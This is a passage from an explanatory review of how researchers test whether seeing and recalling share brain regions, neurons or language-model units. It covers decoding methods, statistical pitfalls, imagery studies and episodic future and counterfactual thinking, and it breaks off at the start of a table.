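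In *Multivariate cross-classification*, Kaplan, Man and Greening (2015) give an example of the simplest version, which is to correlate the pattern for seeing a bell with the pattern for hearing one, then check whether this correlation is higher than the one between seeing a bell and hearing a typewriter. With landmarks, the pattern for seeing the tower should resemble the pattern for recalling the tower more than it resembles the pattern for recalling the Colosseum. The comparison with a different concept is essential because patterns in the same region often resemble one another whatever the concept.

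Cross-task decoding goes a step further. The researcher trains a decoder, a program that sorts activity patterns into categories, to distinguish the two landmarks when people see them. They then test it on patterns from people recalling the landmarks. In an invented region with two voxels, the activity might be:

| | Tower | Colosseum |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | (6, 2) | (2, 6) |
| Recalling, case 1 | (3, 2) | (2, 3) |
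| Recalling, case 2 | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |

A decoder trained on seeing predicts "tower" whenever the first voxel is more active than the second. It classifies every recall trial correctly in case 1 and every one incorrectly in case 2, even though both voxels there are active in both tasks and a new decoder trained on recall would work perfectly.

The same split can occur in real data. Kaplan and colleagues describe an experiment by Dinstein and colleagues in which people made or watched the gestures from rock, paper, scissors. In the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, a decoder could identify the gesture in each condition but failed when the researchers trained it on one condition and tested it on the other. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that separate, intermingled groups of neurons could produce this result.

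But a failure to decode across tasks is not strong evidence that the two tasks differ. Oosterhof and colleagues later succeeded at decoding across making and watching actions in the same region, and Kaplan and colleagues think they may have succeeded because they chose voxels in a better way. The voxels that best distinguish two landmarks when people see them may not be the ones that carry the information in both tasks, so Kaplan and colleagues recommend choosing voxels that respond in both.

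Researchers can also compare relations between patterns, a method called representational similarity analysis. In both people and monkeys, the pattern for a banana is closer to the pattern for a carrot than to the pattern for a face. This shows that the two species organise the objects similarly, but not whether they use the same place in the brain.

### Significant in one task and not in the other

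If a region passes the threshold for seeing the tower but misses it for recalling the tower, that doesn't show that the region is involved in seeing but not in recall.

*Banishing “Black/White Thinking”* illustrates the error with two invented drugs that help mice stay on a rotating rod. One adds 25 seconds, with a standard error of 10, and the other adds 10 seconds, with the same standard error. Only the 25-second effect is significant (p = 0.012 versus p = 0.32). The drugs differ by 15 seconds, but the standard error of that difference is √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the data give no good reason to think one drug is better.

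The error is common. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* cites an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles that found it in about half of those with a factorial design. It is also easy to make when reading brain maps. In a survey for *Confidence Intervals for fMRI Activation Maps*, 83% of 35 undergraduates concluded from a map that one location was significantly more active than another, although the map alone could not establish this.

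Comparing lists of units can repeat the error thousands of times. *Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* describes this problem in lists of genes: a gene with p = 0.009 passes a threshold of 0.01 and one with p = 0.011 fails. In the model above, a unit that ranks 1,310th for reading and 1,311th for recall would count as a reading unit but not a recall unit.

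For a single region, the researcher can test the interaction, which here is the seeing contrast minus the recall contrast. For a whole list, the researcher can compare the overlap with the split-half ceiling, because borderline units drop in and out of the split-half lists too. The researcher can also make the opposite mistake and overlook a difference. *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience* points out that two results can both be significant and still differ greatly in size, so a region on both lists may respond far more in one task.

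### When recall is only weaker

Recalling something usually produces less activity than seeing it. Suppose a region's response is 8 to the tower and 5 to the control when people see them, but 3 and 2 when people recall them. The contrast is 3 for seeing and 1 for recall. With a threshold of 2, the region appears on the seeing map but not the recall map, as if recall happened somewhere else. Yet the ratio of the two responses is almost the same, at 1.6 for seeing and 1.5 for recall.

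Testing the interaction won't fix this. The interaction is 3 − 1 = 2, and with enough data it will be significant, because the region does respond less in recall. The researcher needs to know whether the whole map has shrunk or its shape has changed. The place is the same, with a weaker signal, if every region's contrast falls to about a third, but it has shifted if this region's contrast falls to a third while another region's doubles.

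The researcher can check whether two maps agree by correlating the unthresholded maps, or by comparing the top 1,000 voxels from each task instead of applying one threshold to both. With either method, a weak signal during recall makes the ranking of voxels less reliable, which limits how closely the recall map can match another map.

Weak recall can also distort decoding. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck (2019), in *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification*, simulated two sets of scans with the same underlying patterns but different amounts of noise. Training on the noisier set and testing on the clearer one gave higher accuracy than the reverse, by more than 10 percentage points when the difference in noise was large. A decoder might therefore work when trained on recall and tested on seeing, but not the other way round, only because recall is noisier, and a researcher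 could wrongly build a theory on that asymmetry.

Eger and colleagues found that a decoder for numbers worked when they trained it on digits and tested it on dots, but not the other way round. They took this to support a model in which only some of the neurons that respond to quantities of dots also respond to digits. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also simulated a case in which one set of informative voxels was part of the other, and it too produced an asymmetry. Eger and colleagues may therefore be right, but the asymmetry alone is not enough to show that their model is correct. Reporting both directions at least prevents a researcher from reporting only the better result.

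A more exact check is to calculate how well the patterns would match across tasks if they were identical except in strength. Sandhaeger and Siegel (2023), in *Testing the generalization of neural representations*, do this with the geometric mean. Suppose the separation between the tower and the Colosseum, measured relative to the noise, is 4 during seeing and 1 during recall. Patterns that differ only in strength should then give about √(4 × 1) = 2 across the tasks. If the measured value is 0.5, the patterns probably differ in more than strength, though the researcher still has to test the gap statistically. The formula works for certain measures of distance between patterns, but not for a decoder's percentage of correct answers.

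### When blurring makes maps overlap

Many researchers smooth their scans by averaging each voxel with its neighbours, which reduces noise. Suppose seeing the tower produces a response of 9 in voxel 1 only, and recalling it produces a response of 9 in voxel 3 only. If the researcher averages each voxel with the one on either side, voxel 2 gets a value of 3 in both maps. Voxel 2 now looks like a shared location, although it did not respond in either task.

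Averaging over people can also create false overlap, even without smoothing. For example, seeing might activate voxel 1 and recall voxel 2 in one person. In another, whose brain is arranged slightly differently, seeing might activate voxel 2 and recall voxel 3. Voxel 2 is then active in the group averages for both tasks, even though neither person used it for both.

The way to check whether two maps agree is to compare the tasks within each person, with as little smoothing as possible. In *Tracking Components of Bilingual Language Control in Speech Production*, the language network and a network that responds to many kinds of difficult tasks overlapped slightly in the group-level regions, but not in the regions defined for each person.

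Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, applied the same approach to an old dispute about Broca's area, a region in the left frontal lobe that responds to language and also to tasks such as arithmetic. They scanned 40 people individually and found voxels that responded more to sentences than to lists of non-words, next to voxels that responded more to the non-words, which were harder to remember.

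These two contrasts are opposites, so no voxel could have passed both, and the lack of overlap is not evidence that the two sets of voxels function differently. The useful evidence comes from six other tasks, each done by 13 to 16 people. The non-word voxels responded more to the harder version of almost every task. The sentence voxels in the front part of the area did not, while those in the back part did in two of the six tasks. The functional separation is therefore real but less complete towards the back.

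Even one person's unsmoothed scan is somewhat blurred, because each voxel averages the activity within it. Soto and Narasiwodeyar (2023) tested how this affects decoding in *Improving the validity of neuroimaging decoding tests*. They showed people striped patterns at different angles and positions and recorded from the primary visual cortex, where earlier research had established that the code for position depends on the angle. A decoder trained to identify position at one angle still worked at others, which would normally lead researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the code doesn't depend on angle.

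Their remedy is a second test for a drop in performance between the trained condition and the new one. They would conclude that the two codes are similar only if the decoder works in the new condition and the second test finds no significant drop. This is hard to apply to seeing and recall, since performance may drop simply because recall is weaker.

Sandhaeger and Siegel are stricter, arguing that failing to find a difference can never establish that two patterns are identical. They simulated recordings of the magnetic fields outside the head (MEG), which blur activity far more than fMRI does. Two separate groups of neurons 50 mm apart appeared to share a pattern in 70% of simulated experiments with 1,000 trials and 19 participants. The simulation was an extreme case, because every participant had the same arrangement of neurons and all of these neurons responded more to one condition. But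 comparing the false matches with the value expected for identical patterns exposed most of them, because they were much weaker.

Blurring can make different patterns look alike, so matching patterns for seeing and recalling may still come from different neurons within the same voxels. It can't make identical patterns look different, so if the patterns still differ after a researcher allows for signal strength, the neurons must be doing something different too.

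### A worked case from grammar

*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* is the most thorough example of measuring overlap between lists of units in language models. It covers 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. For each phenomenon, the researchers used 1,000 sentence pairs, each with one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence. Following AlKhamissi and colleagues, they ran a Welch t-test on the absolute value of each unit's activation at the last token and kept the top 1% of units.

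The researchers measured the ceiling on overlap by splitting the pairs in half. The units selected from the two halves overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. As a control, they labelled half of a set of grammatical sentences "ungrammatical". Overlap fell to 1.03%, about what random selection would give, so the method doesn't keep selecting the same units when the labels mark no real difference.

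The overlap between different phenomena ranged from 0.05% to 86%. The researchers were most interested in agreement, where one word's form has to match another's. English has agreement between determiners and nouns ("these towers"), between subjects and verbs ("the tower stands"), and between words like "herself" and the person they refer to. Phenomena from different agreement types overlapped by 15% to 23% on average, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other kinds of grammar. Selecting 0.5% or 5% of the units gave similar patterns.

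The title slightly overstates these results. Even against the lowest ceiling, 63%, a 23% overlap is only just over a third of what was possible. That ceiling is also too low, because the researchers calculated it from 500 pairs but calculated the overlaps from all 1,000. Different types of agreement share far more units than chance predicts, but most units on any two lists still differ.

In another control, the researchers replaced a noun or verb in grammatical sentences with a different word, which changed the meaning but not the grammar. Units selected with these sentences overlapped with the agreement units by 13%, which is close to the lowest overlap between different agreement types (15%) and higher than the overlap with other kinds of grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to an unexpected word, whether or not it breaks a rule.

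The study also shows that a ceiling estimated from too little data can be too low. One of the other sentence sets had only 40 pairs, or 20 in each half. The units it identified overlapped more with those from the main set than the units from its two halves did with each other. Measured against this ceiling, the two sets would agree more than perfectly, which is impossible.

These comparisons are all between grammatical phenomena, not between perception and recall. Every condition gave the models a sentence to process, and none required them to retrieve a fact that the sentence didn't supply.

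## Seeing and recalling in the brain

Neuroscientists have compared seeing with recalling for decades, but the recall they study is nearly always visual imagery, in which people picture something that isn't in front of them. Most of the results below are therefore about recalling what a thing looks like. They may not hold for recalling facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, and researchers usually test language models on facts.

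### From shared regions to a forward shift

In 2000, O'Craven and Kanwisher reported that the face area became active when people pictured faces, and that the parahippocampal place area (PPA) became active when they pictured places. The PPA is a region on the underside of the brain that responds more to scenes than to faces. At the scale of whole regions, seeing and recalling appeared to use the same place.

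Ganis, Thompson and Kosslyn (2004), in *Brain areas underlying visual mental imagery and visual perception*, set out to measure the greatest overlap they could find between the two. Participants either pictured simple objects or looked at faint drawings of them, then judged details of the drawing. The vast majority of active voxels were active in both conditions. Some of this overlap probably came from the judging, which both conditions required.

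Cichy and colleagues (2012) compared activity patterns instead of counting voxels, and found that the patterns for imagined objects predicted the patterns for seen ones, for both the object's category and its location. Within the limits of fMRI, seeing and imagining therefore shared a direction in the space of activity patterns as well as a brain region.

The brain areas active in seeing and recalling can overlap heavily and still be in slightly different places. Steel, Billings and colleagues (2021), in *A network linking scene perception and spatial memory systems*, looked for such a shift by making two maps for each of 14 people. For the viewing map, participants looked at pictures, and the main contrast was scenes against faces. A stricter contrast, scenes against faces and objects together, gave the same result. For the recall map, participants pictured places they knew personally, such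 as their own house, and this was compared with picturing people they knew, such as their mother.

Everyone had three recall areas towards the back of the brain, each paired with one of three known scene-perception areas. In every pair, the centre of the recall area was further forward.

| Surface of the brain | Scene-perception area | Average forward shift, in standard deviations across people | How the recall area overlaps it |
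|---|---|---|---|
| Outer side | Occipital place area | 4.4 | Partly, and less than on the other two surfaces |
| Underside | PPA | 3.2 | Starts inside it and continues past its front edge |
| Inner side | Medial place area | 1.6 | Contains all of it, at the back |

The evidence for the shift is strong. If recall did not move the centre, the chance of all 14 people showing a forward shift on a given surface would be 1 in 16,384. The shift was measured within each person, so averaging differently shaped brains cannot have created it. Weak recall is also a poor explanation, because a uniformly weaker signal would shrink the active area without moving its centre far.

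Although the centres are shifted, all of the tissue on the inner side of the brain that responds to seen scenes also responds to recalled places. Reporting only the distance between the centres would make the two tasks look more separate than they are, while reporting only the overlap could miss the shift.

Unlike activity for recalled places, activity for recalled faces was centred on the corresponding perceptual area, the face area, in the ten people compared (p = 0.91 for a shift). That null result is weak evidence on its own, but Steel and colleagues also tested the difference directly and found that activity shifted further forward for recalled places than for recalled faces on every surface. They got a similar result with a scanning method that recovers more signal from the part of the temporal lobe where fMRI often loses it.

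It's unclear which pattern the Eiffel Tower would follow. Someone might recall it as a single recognisable object, in which case it could follow the pattern for faces, or as a place where they once stood.

### Familiar places and unfamiliar pictures

In the 2021 experiment, people recalled their own homes and other places they knew well, but for the viewing map they looked at general pictures of scenes. The forward shift might therefore come partly from familiarity, and not only from the difference between viewing and recalling.

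A second experiment in the same paper makes this a serious possibility. Participants watched panning videos, made from Google Street View, of places they knew and places only another participant knew. The recall areas responded more to the familiar places, and this difference was larger there than in the scene-perception areas. So familiarity activates the recall areas even when the place is on the screen. Early visual cortex showed no such difference, so greater attention to the familiar videos is unlikely to explain the result.

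Personal memories also contain much more than a view. Steel and colleagues later pointed out that a memory of your mother's kitchen may include where the house is, the smell of a cake and a particular birthday. Any of these could activate a region that has little to do with what the kitchen looks like.

To remove these associations, Steel, Garcia and colleagues taught 17 people 20 outdoor places in virtual reality (*Scene Perception and Visuospatial Memory Converge at the Anterior Edge*, 2023). The places were in five cities, and none of the participants recognised them from real life. Participants studied each place for 20 seconds at a time, in at least five rounds, and learned an invented name for it, such as "Scallop path".

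In one condition, people saw a single 45-degree view of each place, with the rest hidden behind a grey screen. In another they saw 270 degrees, and in the third they could walk along a street and look around the corner. In the scanner, they read a place's name and pictured one view of it for 10 seconds. This instruction was the same in all three conditions, so the conditions differed in how much people knew about what lay beyond the view.

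In a whole-brain analysis, activity in three patches varied with how much of the surroundings people knew. Each patch was immediately in front of a scene-perception area, and the three matched the recall areas that the researchers had found by having the same people recall personal memories. Activity patterns in the patches also differed depending on which place people were recalling.

This is good evidence that recall areas respond to remembered surroundings even when people have no personal history with them. It is weaker evidence about how far recall moves the centre of activity, because the researchers still located the recall areas by contrasting participants' own familiar places with people they knew, and the new contrast compared larger remembered places with smaller ones. Every participant also learned the same set of streets and the same set of single views, so some streets may simply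 have been more memorable. The main predictions avoid this problem because they concern how the effect of size differs between recall areas and scene-perception areas.

Tang, Panek and colleagues (2026), in *Scene Perception–Memory Pairing Extends to the Superior Parietal Cortex*, examined a fourth, more recently discovered scene-perception area near the top of the brain. It responds to first-person views of movement through a scene and seems to help people find their way by sight. Because such an area might need little memory, the pattern could plausibly have failed there. But in two groups of 12 people, recalling scenes activated a region immediately in front of this area and slightly higher up.

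| Experiment | What people saw | What people recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Steel and colleagues, 2021 | Pictures of scenes and faces | Their own familiar places and people |
| Steel and colleagues, 2023 | Brief views of places learned in virtual reality | The same learned places |
| Tang and colleagues, Edinburgh | Photographs of unfamiliar scenes and faces | Their own photographs of familiar places and people |
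| Tang and colleagues, Dartmouth | Videos of unfamiliar scenes and faces | A room in a friend's house, against the friend's photograph, dancing or conversation |

The two 2026 experiments match the type of stimulus better. In Edinburgh, people looked at photographs and then pictured photographs. At Dartmouth, participants watched moving scenes and then imagined looking around a room. Neither experiment matches familiarity, because people saw only unfamiliar things and recalled only familiar ones.

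Scans of people at rest, doing neither task, give some support for the division. Activity in the new scene-perception area rose and fell mostly with activity in the other scene-perception areas, while activity in the new recall area followed the other recall areas. Familiarity with the pictures can't have produced that pattern directly, although the researchers chose the regions using the mismatched contrasts.

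A study could test whether familiarity causes the forward shift by showing people photographs of their own kitchens, having them picture the same photographs while looking at a blank screen, and using the same control for both tasks. If the centre of activity were still further forward during recall, familiarity could not be the cause.

### The axis code

Evidence from individual neurons has come more slowly than evidence from fMRI, because few patients have electrodes in the right part of the brain. Medical Xpress' *Imagining a face reactivates face-detecting neurons in humans* (2021) describes an early result in which a group of neurons in the ventral temporal cortex, on the underside of the temporal lobe, responded in the same pattern when a participant saw a face and when they later pictured it. The researchers could tell from this activity which face the participant was thinking about.

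*A shared code for perceiving and imagining objects* (Wadia and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) reports a much broader experiment. The researchers recorded 714 neurons in the ventral temporal cortex of 16 patients with epilepsy, about 45 per patient. Of these, 456 responded selectively to pictures in at least one of five categories: faces, plants, text, animals and other objects.

Knowing that a neuron prefers animals to plants is not enough to predict its response to a particular dog. To describe each neuron more exactly, the researchers used what they call an axis code:

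1. They passed every picture through AlexNet, an artificial neural network for classifying photographs, and recorded the activations deep inside it.
2. They reduced these activations to 50 numbers, the principal components, which capture the main ways in which the pictures differ. Each picture became a point in a space with 50 dimensions.
3. For each neuron, they found 50 weights that best predicted its firing from a picture's 50 numbers. These weights define the neuron's preferred axis, a line through the space.
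4. They predicted the response to any picture by projecting its point onto that axis:

response = baseline + (weight 1 × feature 1) + … + (weight 50 × feature 50)

The neuron fires more for pictures further along the axis. Moving a picture at right angles to the axis should not affect how much the neuron fires, however much the picture's appearance changes.

An invented version with two features shows why this takes more than one neuron. The last two columns list each neuron's changes from its baseline.

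| Picture | Features | Neuron 1, with axis (0.6, 0.8) | Neuron 2, with axis (0.8, −0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower | (10, 0) | 6 | 8 |
| Teacup | (2, 6) | 6 | −2 |

Neuron 1 responds equally to the tower and the teacup, so a researcher can't tell from it alone which one the person was looking at. Neuron 2 responds differently to them. Neither is a "tower neuron", but the researcher can use both responses to calculate the point that represents the tower: 6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 8 × (0.8, −0.6) = (10, 0).

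The axis code fitted 367 of the 456 selective neurons, or about 80%. *Computational single-neuron mechanisms of visual object coding in the human temporal lobe* provides independent support. In the fusiform gyrus, part of the ventral temporal cortex, it reports axis coding in 41% of visually responsive recording channels on the left and 44% on the right. One channel's axis ran from natural to artificial objects.

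### The same axes with closed eyes

Six of the 16 patients then closed their eyes and pictured some of the objects they had seen. Of the 107 axis-tuned neurons in these six patients, 43 (40%) became active again. Each neuron's response to an imagined object was also proportional to that object's position on the axis found during viewing. In the invented example, when a patient pictured the tower, neuron 1's response would again rise by about 6 and neuron 2's by about 8.

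The researchers could therefore use the code from viewing to work out what someone was picturing, a case of the cross-task decoding described earlier. According to Simons Foundation's *Seeing and imagining are handled by the same brain cells* (2026), they chose either the right picture from their collection or a close one, such as a different pair of headphones, or a pot instead of a teacup. The axis code makes this kind of mistake likely. If the two neurons respond at 6 and 7 instead of 6 and 8, the calculated point moves from (10, 0) to (9.2, 0.6), and the nearest picture may be of something that only looks like the tower.

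A pot and a teacup are similar in meaning as well as shape, so the mistakes alone don't show that the code is visual. According to *A neuronal basis for mental imagery* (Fleming and Dijkstra, 2026), when the researchers compared the two explanations, a visual code accounted for the activity better than a semantic one.

The code also matters for deciding whether two tasks use the same place, because a neuron could be active in both but play a different part in each. If the neuron keeps its preferred axis, that is much better evidence than shared activity that it is doing the same thing in both tasks. If enough neurons keep their axes, the pattern that distinguishes the tower from a teacup will keep its direction too.

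### What the other 60% were doing

The 40% figure is uncertain. A simple 95% confidence interval for 43 of 107 neurons runs from about 31% to 50%, and the true uncertainty is probably larger because the neurons came from only six people. The method of counting also affects the figure. Wadia's earlier doctoral dissertation, *How We Imagine* (2024), covered 12 patients. It reported axis tuning in 218 of 384 visually responsive neurons (57%) and reactivation in about half the neurons in this part of the brain.

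The other 64 neurons failed a statistical test, but they were not necessarily silent during imagery. Some may have responded too weakly or irregularly to pass. Fleming and Dijkstra think 40% is probably a lower bound on the overlap, because the recordings are noisy and the result depends on the choice of model.

A ceiling would make the number easier to interpret, as it does for lists of units. To estimate it, the researchers could count how many of the 107 neurons pass the same test when patients look at the same few objects again, with as many viewing trials as there were imagery trials.

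Some neurons probably dropped out during imagery. The paper reports that some neurons were active only in perception, some only in imagery, and some in both. The 40% is a share of the neurons that had already shown axis tuning during viewing, so it excludes those active only in imagery. Calculating it from a different group, such as all the neurons active in imagery, could give a different percentage.

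A decoder could also easily distinguish seeing from imagining using a small number of neurons, so imagining an object does not reproduce the whole pattern of activity from seeing it. Fleming and Dijkstra note that nobody yet knows which difference the decoder was using. It probably wasn't just a weaker signal during imagining, because Wadia says in KIOS's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) that the reactivated neurons fired about as strongly as they had during seeing.

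One possibility is that the brain marks imagined objects as imagined. A simpler one is that some neurons respond to any visual input. The patients had their eyes open when they looked at the pictures and closed when they imagined them, so such neurons would respond differently in the two conditions without representing anything about imagination. Asking patients to imagine objects while looking at an unrelated pattern would help to separate these explanations.

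None of this shows that reactivation produces the experience of an image. Fleming and Dijkstra cite evidence that people with aphantasia, who report no mental images, can activate similar brain areas and do tasks that rely on reactivating perception. Shared neurons may be necessary but not sufficient for vivid imagery.

### Concept cells and cued recall

The hippocampus and neighbouring regions, further into the temporal lobe, represent objects differently. The best-known cells there are concept cells, which can respond both to pictures of a particular person and to that person's name. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory*, a study of 3,173 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus, reports a region code, in which a neuron responds to objects within one area of the feature space.

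The invented tower at (10, 0) illustrates the difference. A region-coding neuron centred on that point would fire for the tower and for something similar at (9, 1), but not for a distant object at (20, 0). Neuron 1 in the earlier table would respond more to the distant object (0.6 × 20 = 12) than to the tower. So two brain areas that respond to the same tower may represent it in different forms.

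Concept cells also reveal a problem with treating "seeing" and "recalling" as separate conditions. Ison and colleagues recorded a neuron that responded to a patient's relative, then began to respond to the Eiffel Tower after the patient saw the relative pictured in front of it. Measured above the resting rate, the new response was 42% as strong as the original.

The obvious interpretation is cued recall, in which the tower reminded the patient of the relative and the neuron responded to the relative. The neuron may instead have come to represent the tower and the relative as a pair. In both cases, a researcher who recorded this response to a photograph of the tower would be measuring something besides perception of the tower.

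That affects any localizer that uses familiar pictures. A photograph of the tower can activate neurons for Paris, a holiday or a person who was there, and contrasting it with an unfamiliar building will leave all of this activity in the map. Some of the overlap between seeing and recalling may therefore exist because people recall things whenever they see something they know. Unfamiliar pictures reduce this problem, but they create the mismatch in familiarity that complicates the experiments on places.

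A concept cell can respond to the written name "Eiffel Tower" even though the reader is not seeing the tower, which blurs the distinction between seeing and recalling. In the ventral temporal cortex, by contrast, the code is closely tied to appearance. A researcher recording from concept cells could therefore reach a different answer about whether seeing and recalling use the same neurons than one recording from the ventral temporal cortex.

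### Replay or transformation

According to the replay view, often called sensory reinstatement, people remember what something looked like by reproducing the brain activity that occurred when they saw it. The activity may be weaker and less precise during recall, but its pattern is otherwise the same. The review *Mental Imagery* describes imagery this way, as a weak form of perception.

Favila and colleagues argued in 2020 that recall transforms perceptual activity rather than replaying it. If they are right, activity during recall should differ systematically from activity during perception, for example by moving to other regions or representing other features. The forward shift for places fits this view well. So does the lack of detail in most people's memories, though a weak and noisy replay would also lose detail.

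The two views predict different response patterns during recall. If seeing the tower and the Colosseum produces responses of (8, 2) and (2, 8) in two voxels, weak replay might produce (4, 1) and (1, 4), which halves every response but leaves the direction that separates the landmarks unchanged. A transformation might produce (4, 4) and (1, 1), which separates the landmarks along a direction at right angles to the original one.

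*A transformation from vision to imagery in the human brain* (2025) tested for such changes with fMRI. In early visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process input from the eyes, activity during imagery had about half as many dimensions as activity during vision, and the remaining dimensions pointed in new directions. Reconstructions from the imagery dimensions accounted for only 25% to 50% of the variance in activity during vision.

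If vision and imagery each used a single direction, the share of variance that one explained in the other would be the square of the cosine of the angle between them. A share of 50% would correspond to an angle of 45 degrees, and 25% to 60 degrees. The real case has many dimensions, and part of the loss comes from dimensions that imagery doesn't use at all. But simple weakening cannot explain a result like this, because it would make the responses smaller without changing the dimensions they lie along.

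The imagery dimensions still encoded roughly the same features as the main dimensions of vision. A decoder trained on one task can therefore succeed on the other, even though one pattern is a transformed version of the other. Successful decoding shows that seeing and recalling share something, but not that recall is an exact replay.

The content a region represents can also change. According to *Semantic and emotional content of imagined representations in human occipitotemporal cortex*, one large region was active both when people saw objects and when they imagined them, but the patterns within it represented different features in the two conditions.

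Both views could be partly right, in different areas. *Mental Imagery* concludes that the patterns for seeing and imagining become more alike from early visual areas to later ones. The 2025 experiment found a large transformation in early visual cortex, while Wadia and colleagues recorded neurons much further along, many of which kept their axes. This explanation fits the evidence, but the two experiments used such different methods that comparing them directly is risky.

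### The study that Science News reported

In April 2026, two weeks after the paper in *Science*, Science News published Bradford's *Imagination is not just replaying what we see and hear* (2026). It covered a study by Nathan Anderson, Rodrigo Braga and colleagues in *Neuron*, and described the findings as differing from those of earlier work. The researchers had first released the study as a preprint, *Distinct distributed brain networks dissociate self-generated mental states*.

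Europa Press' *El hallazgo sobre el cerebro que explica por qué “ves” y “escuchas” cosas en tu mente* reports that eight participants each completed eight fMRI sessions, producing more than 60 hours of data in total. This allowed the researchers to map the sensory and association networks separately in each person. Association cortex combines information from several senses and from memory. The design is strong for locating activity within a brain, but eight people are not many for estimating how common a pattern is.

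People in a brain scanner imagined scenarios such as a castle on a hill or a child's birthday party, then rated what had been in their minds. The researchers compared brain activity during imagining with activity during looking at scenes or listening to speech. Imagined scenes activated regions in or near the default network, a set of association areas involved in memory and daydreaming, while imagined speech activated regions in or near the language network.

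Both kinds of imagining overlapped with the matching kind of perception, but mostly in association cortex and much less in the neighbouring sensory areas. This differs from a simple replay account, which would predict substantial overlap in the sensory areas too. Activity in the higher-level networks was also related to how vivid people found their imagery.

In Discover's *Imagination Isn't Just Memory Replay*, Braga says that the older theory needs refining but that the result doesn't overturn it, because the strongest overlap comes at later stages, after the brain has turned sensation into meaning. Van Caenegem (2024) combined 439 imaging experiments on visual, auditory and motor imagery and found a similar pattern. Each kind of imagery relied mainly on the higher-level regions involved in the corresponding real experience.

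The contrast with Wadia and colleagues is therefore smaller than the headlines suggest. They recorded in the ventral temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, and did not test whether imagery reactivates neurons in early visual cortex. Their patients also pictured particular objects that they had recently seen. Someone imagining an unspecified castle has no particular picture to reproduce, and may need less visual detail. (Imagining a new scenario is also a different task from recalling an old one.)

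### Adjacent regions, shared neurons and one code

Recalling a place activates cortex further forward than seeing it does, about 40% of object neurons become active again, and a decoder trained on brain activity during seeing also works during imagining. These results can look contradictory. An invented strip of cortex, with four patches 5 mm apart, shows how all three could occur together. The numbers are contrast scores.

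| | Patch 1 (back) | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 (front) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing scenes, minus seeing faces | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Recalling places, minus recalling people | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The centre of activity is at position 1.7 during viewing and 2.7 during recall, a forward shift of about 5 mm. But patches 1, 2 and 3 respond in both tasks. A researcher who measured the shift would report adjacent regions, while one who counted the patches active in both tasks would report a large overlap.

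Patch 2 might, for example, contain ten neurons that respond when people see scenes. If four became active again during recall, with the same axes, and six stayed inactive, recordings from an electrode there would show a reactivation rate of 40%. A decoder could identify the recalled place from the four, since their code is unchanged, and a second decoder could use the other six to tell recalling from seeing.

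Even a single patch may be divided by depth, because the cortex is made of thin layers of cells. *Laminar dissociation of feedforward and feedback in high-level ventral visual cortex* (2024) reports that signals from earlier areas and those returning from later ones separate across these layers during perception and imagery. An ordinary voxel spans several layers, so it would combine the two.

The example shows only that the findings are compatible. The actual findings come from different stimuli and different parts of the brain. Steel and colleagues found the forward shift for places but not for faces, while Wadia and colleagues tested faces, plants, text, animals and objects. The neuron recordings do not show what cells in the recall areas for places do, and the fMRI experiments cannot show whether those cells use the same axes for recall as for seeing.

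Electrodes on both sides of the front edge of PPA could provide the missing evidence. Patients would look at photographs of familiar places and then recall the same places. If neurons in front of the edge responded along the same axes in both tasks, the forward shift would reflect a change in which neurons were most active, while the code stayed the same. If their axes changed, or if they responded to the surroundings instead of the view, then recall would involve a different representation in a neighbouring area.

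## Recalling and imagining alternatives in the brain

Someone who remembers queueing for the Eiffel Tower's lift can also picture doing it again next summer, imagine how the afternoon would have gone if the lift had broken down, or work out what language the signs would be in if the tower stood in Rome. Researchers often group these three tasks as imagination, but only the last two are counterfactual, because a visit next summer contradicts nothing the person knows.

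*Episodic future thinking and episodic counterfactual thinking* (Schacter, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) defines episodic future thinking as simulating possible events in one's own future, and episodic counterfactual thinking as simulating events that could have happened in one's own past. The Rome question, however, need not involve anyone's own past. *Counterfactual Reasoning as the Missing Link Between Statistical AI and Human Cognition*, a 2026 review, suggests that episodic simulation and counterfactual reasoning probably share mechanisms but are not identical.

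### Past and future events

In *Remembering the past and imagining the future*, Addis, Wong and Schacter (2007) showed people in an fMRI scanner a noun for 20 seconds and asked them to recall an event from their past or imagine one that might happen in their future. The event had to fall within a set period of a week, a year, or 5 to 20 years. People pressed a button once they had an event in mind and spent the remaining time elaborating on it.

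During elaboration, past and future events activated very similar regions, in the network that people use to retrieve autobiographical memories. During construction, both kinds of event activated the left hippocampus and areas towards the back of the brain that process visual and spatial information, but future events also activated the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, and the left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex. Only future events activated the right hippocampus.

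A mundane explanation for the overlap is recasting, a term De Brigard, Addis and colleagues (2013) use in *Remembering what could have happened*. Someone asked to imagine going up the tower next year could just remember the last time and change the date, which would make the "future" condition another memory condition.

To prevent this, Addis and colleagues ran an experiment in 2009 in which people imagined events that each combined a person, an object and a place from different memories. They set some events in the future and others in the past. Imagining past and future events activated the same core network as remembering, which includes the medial temporal lobe, the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate cortex. Within that network, one subsystem was more active during remembering and another during imagining, whether the imagined event was in the future or the past.

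This suggests that some of the differences found in 2007 came from constructing a new event and had little to do with the future. *Time in mind*, a 2026 review, similarly argues that the core network supports both remembering past events and imagining future ones, and that it is somewhat specialised by content but not strictly specialised for the future.

### Changing how a memory turned out

De Brigard and colleagues studied imagined alternatives to real memories. About eight days before the scan, 17 people each described 100 specific events from their lives. The researchers split the most suitable events into a context, an action and an outcome, and changed one of these parts in the counterfactual conditions. In the scanner, people saw the three parts for 10 seconds, pressed a button when they had the event in mind, and then elaborated on it. For the control task, they silently made a sentence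 that put three objects in order of size.

| Condition | Example | Seconds to button press | Vividness (1–5) | Likelihood (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
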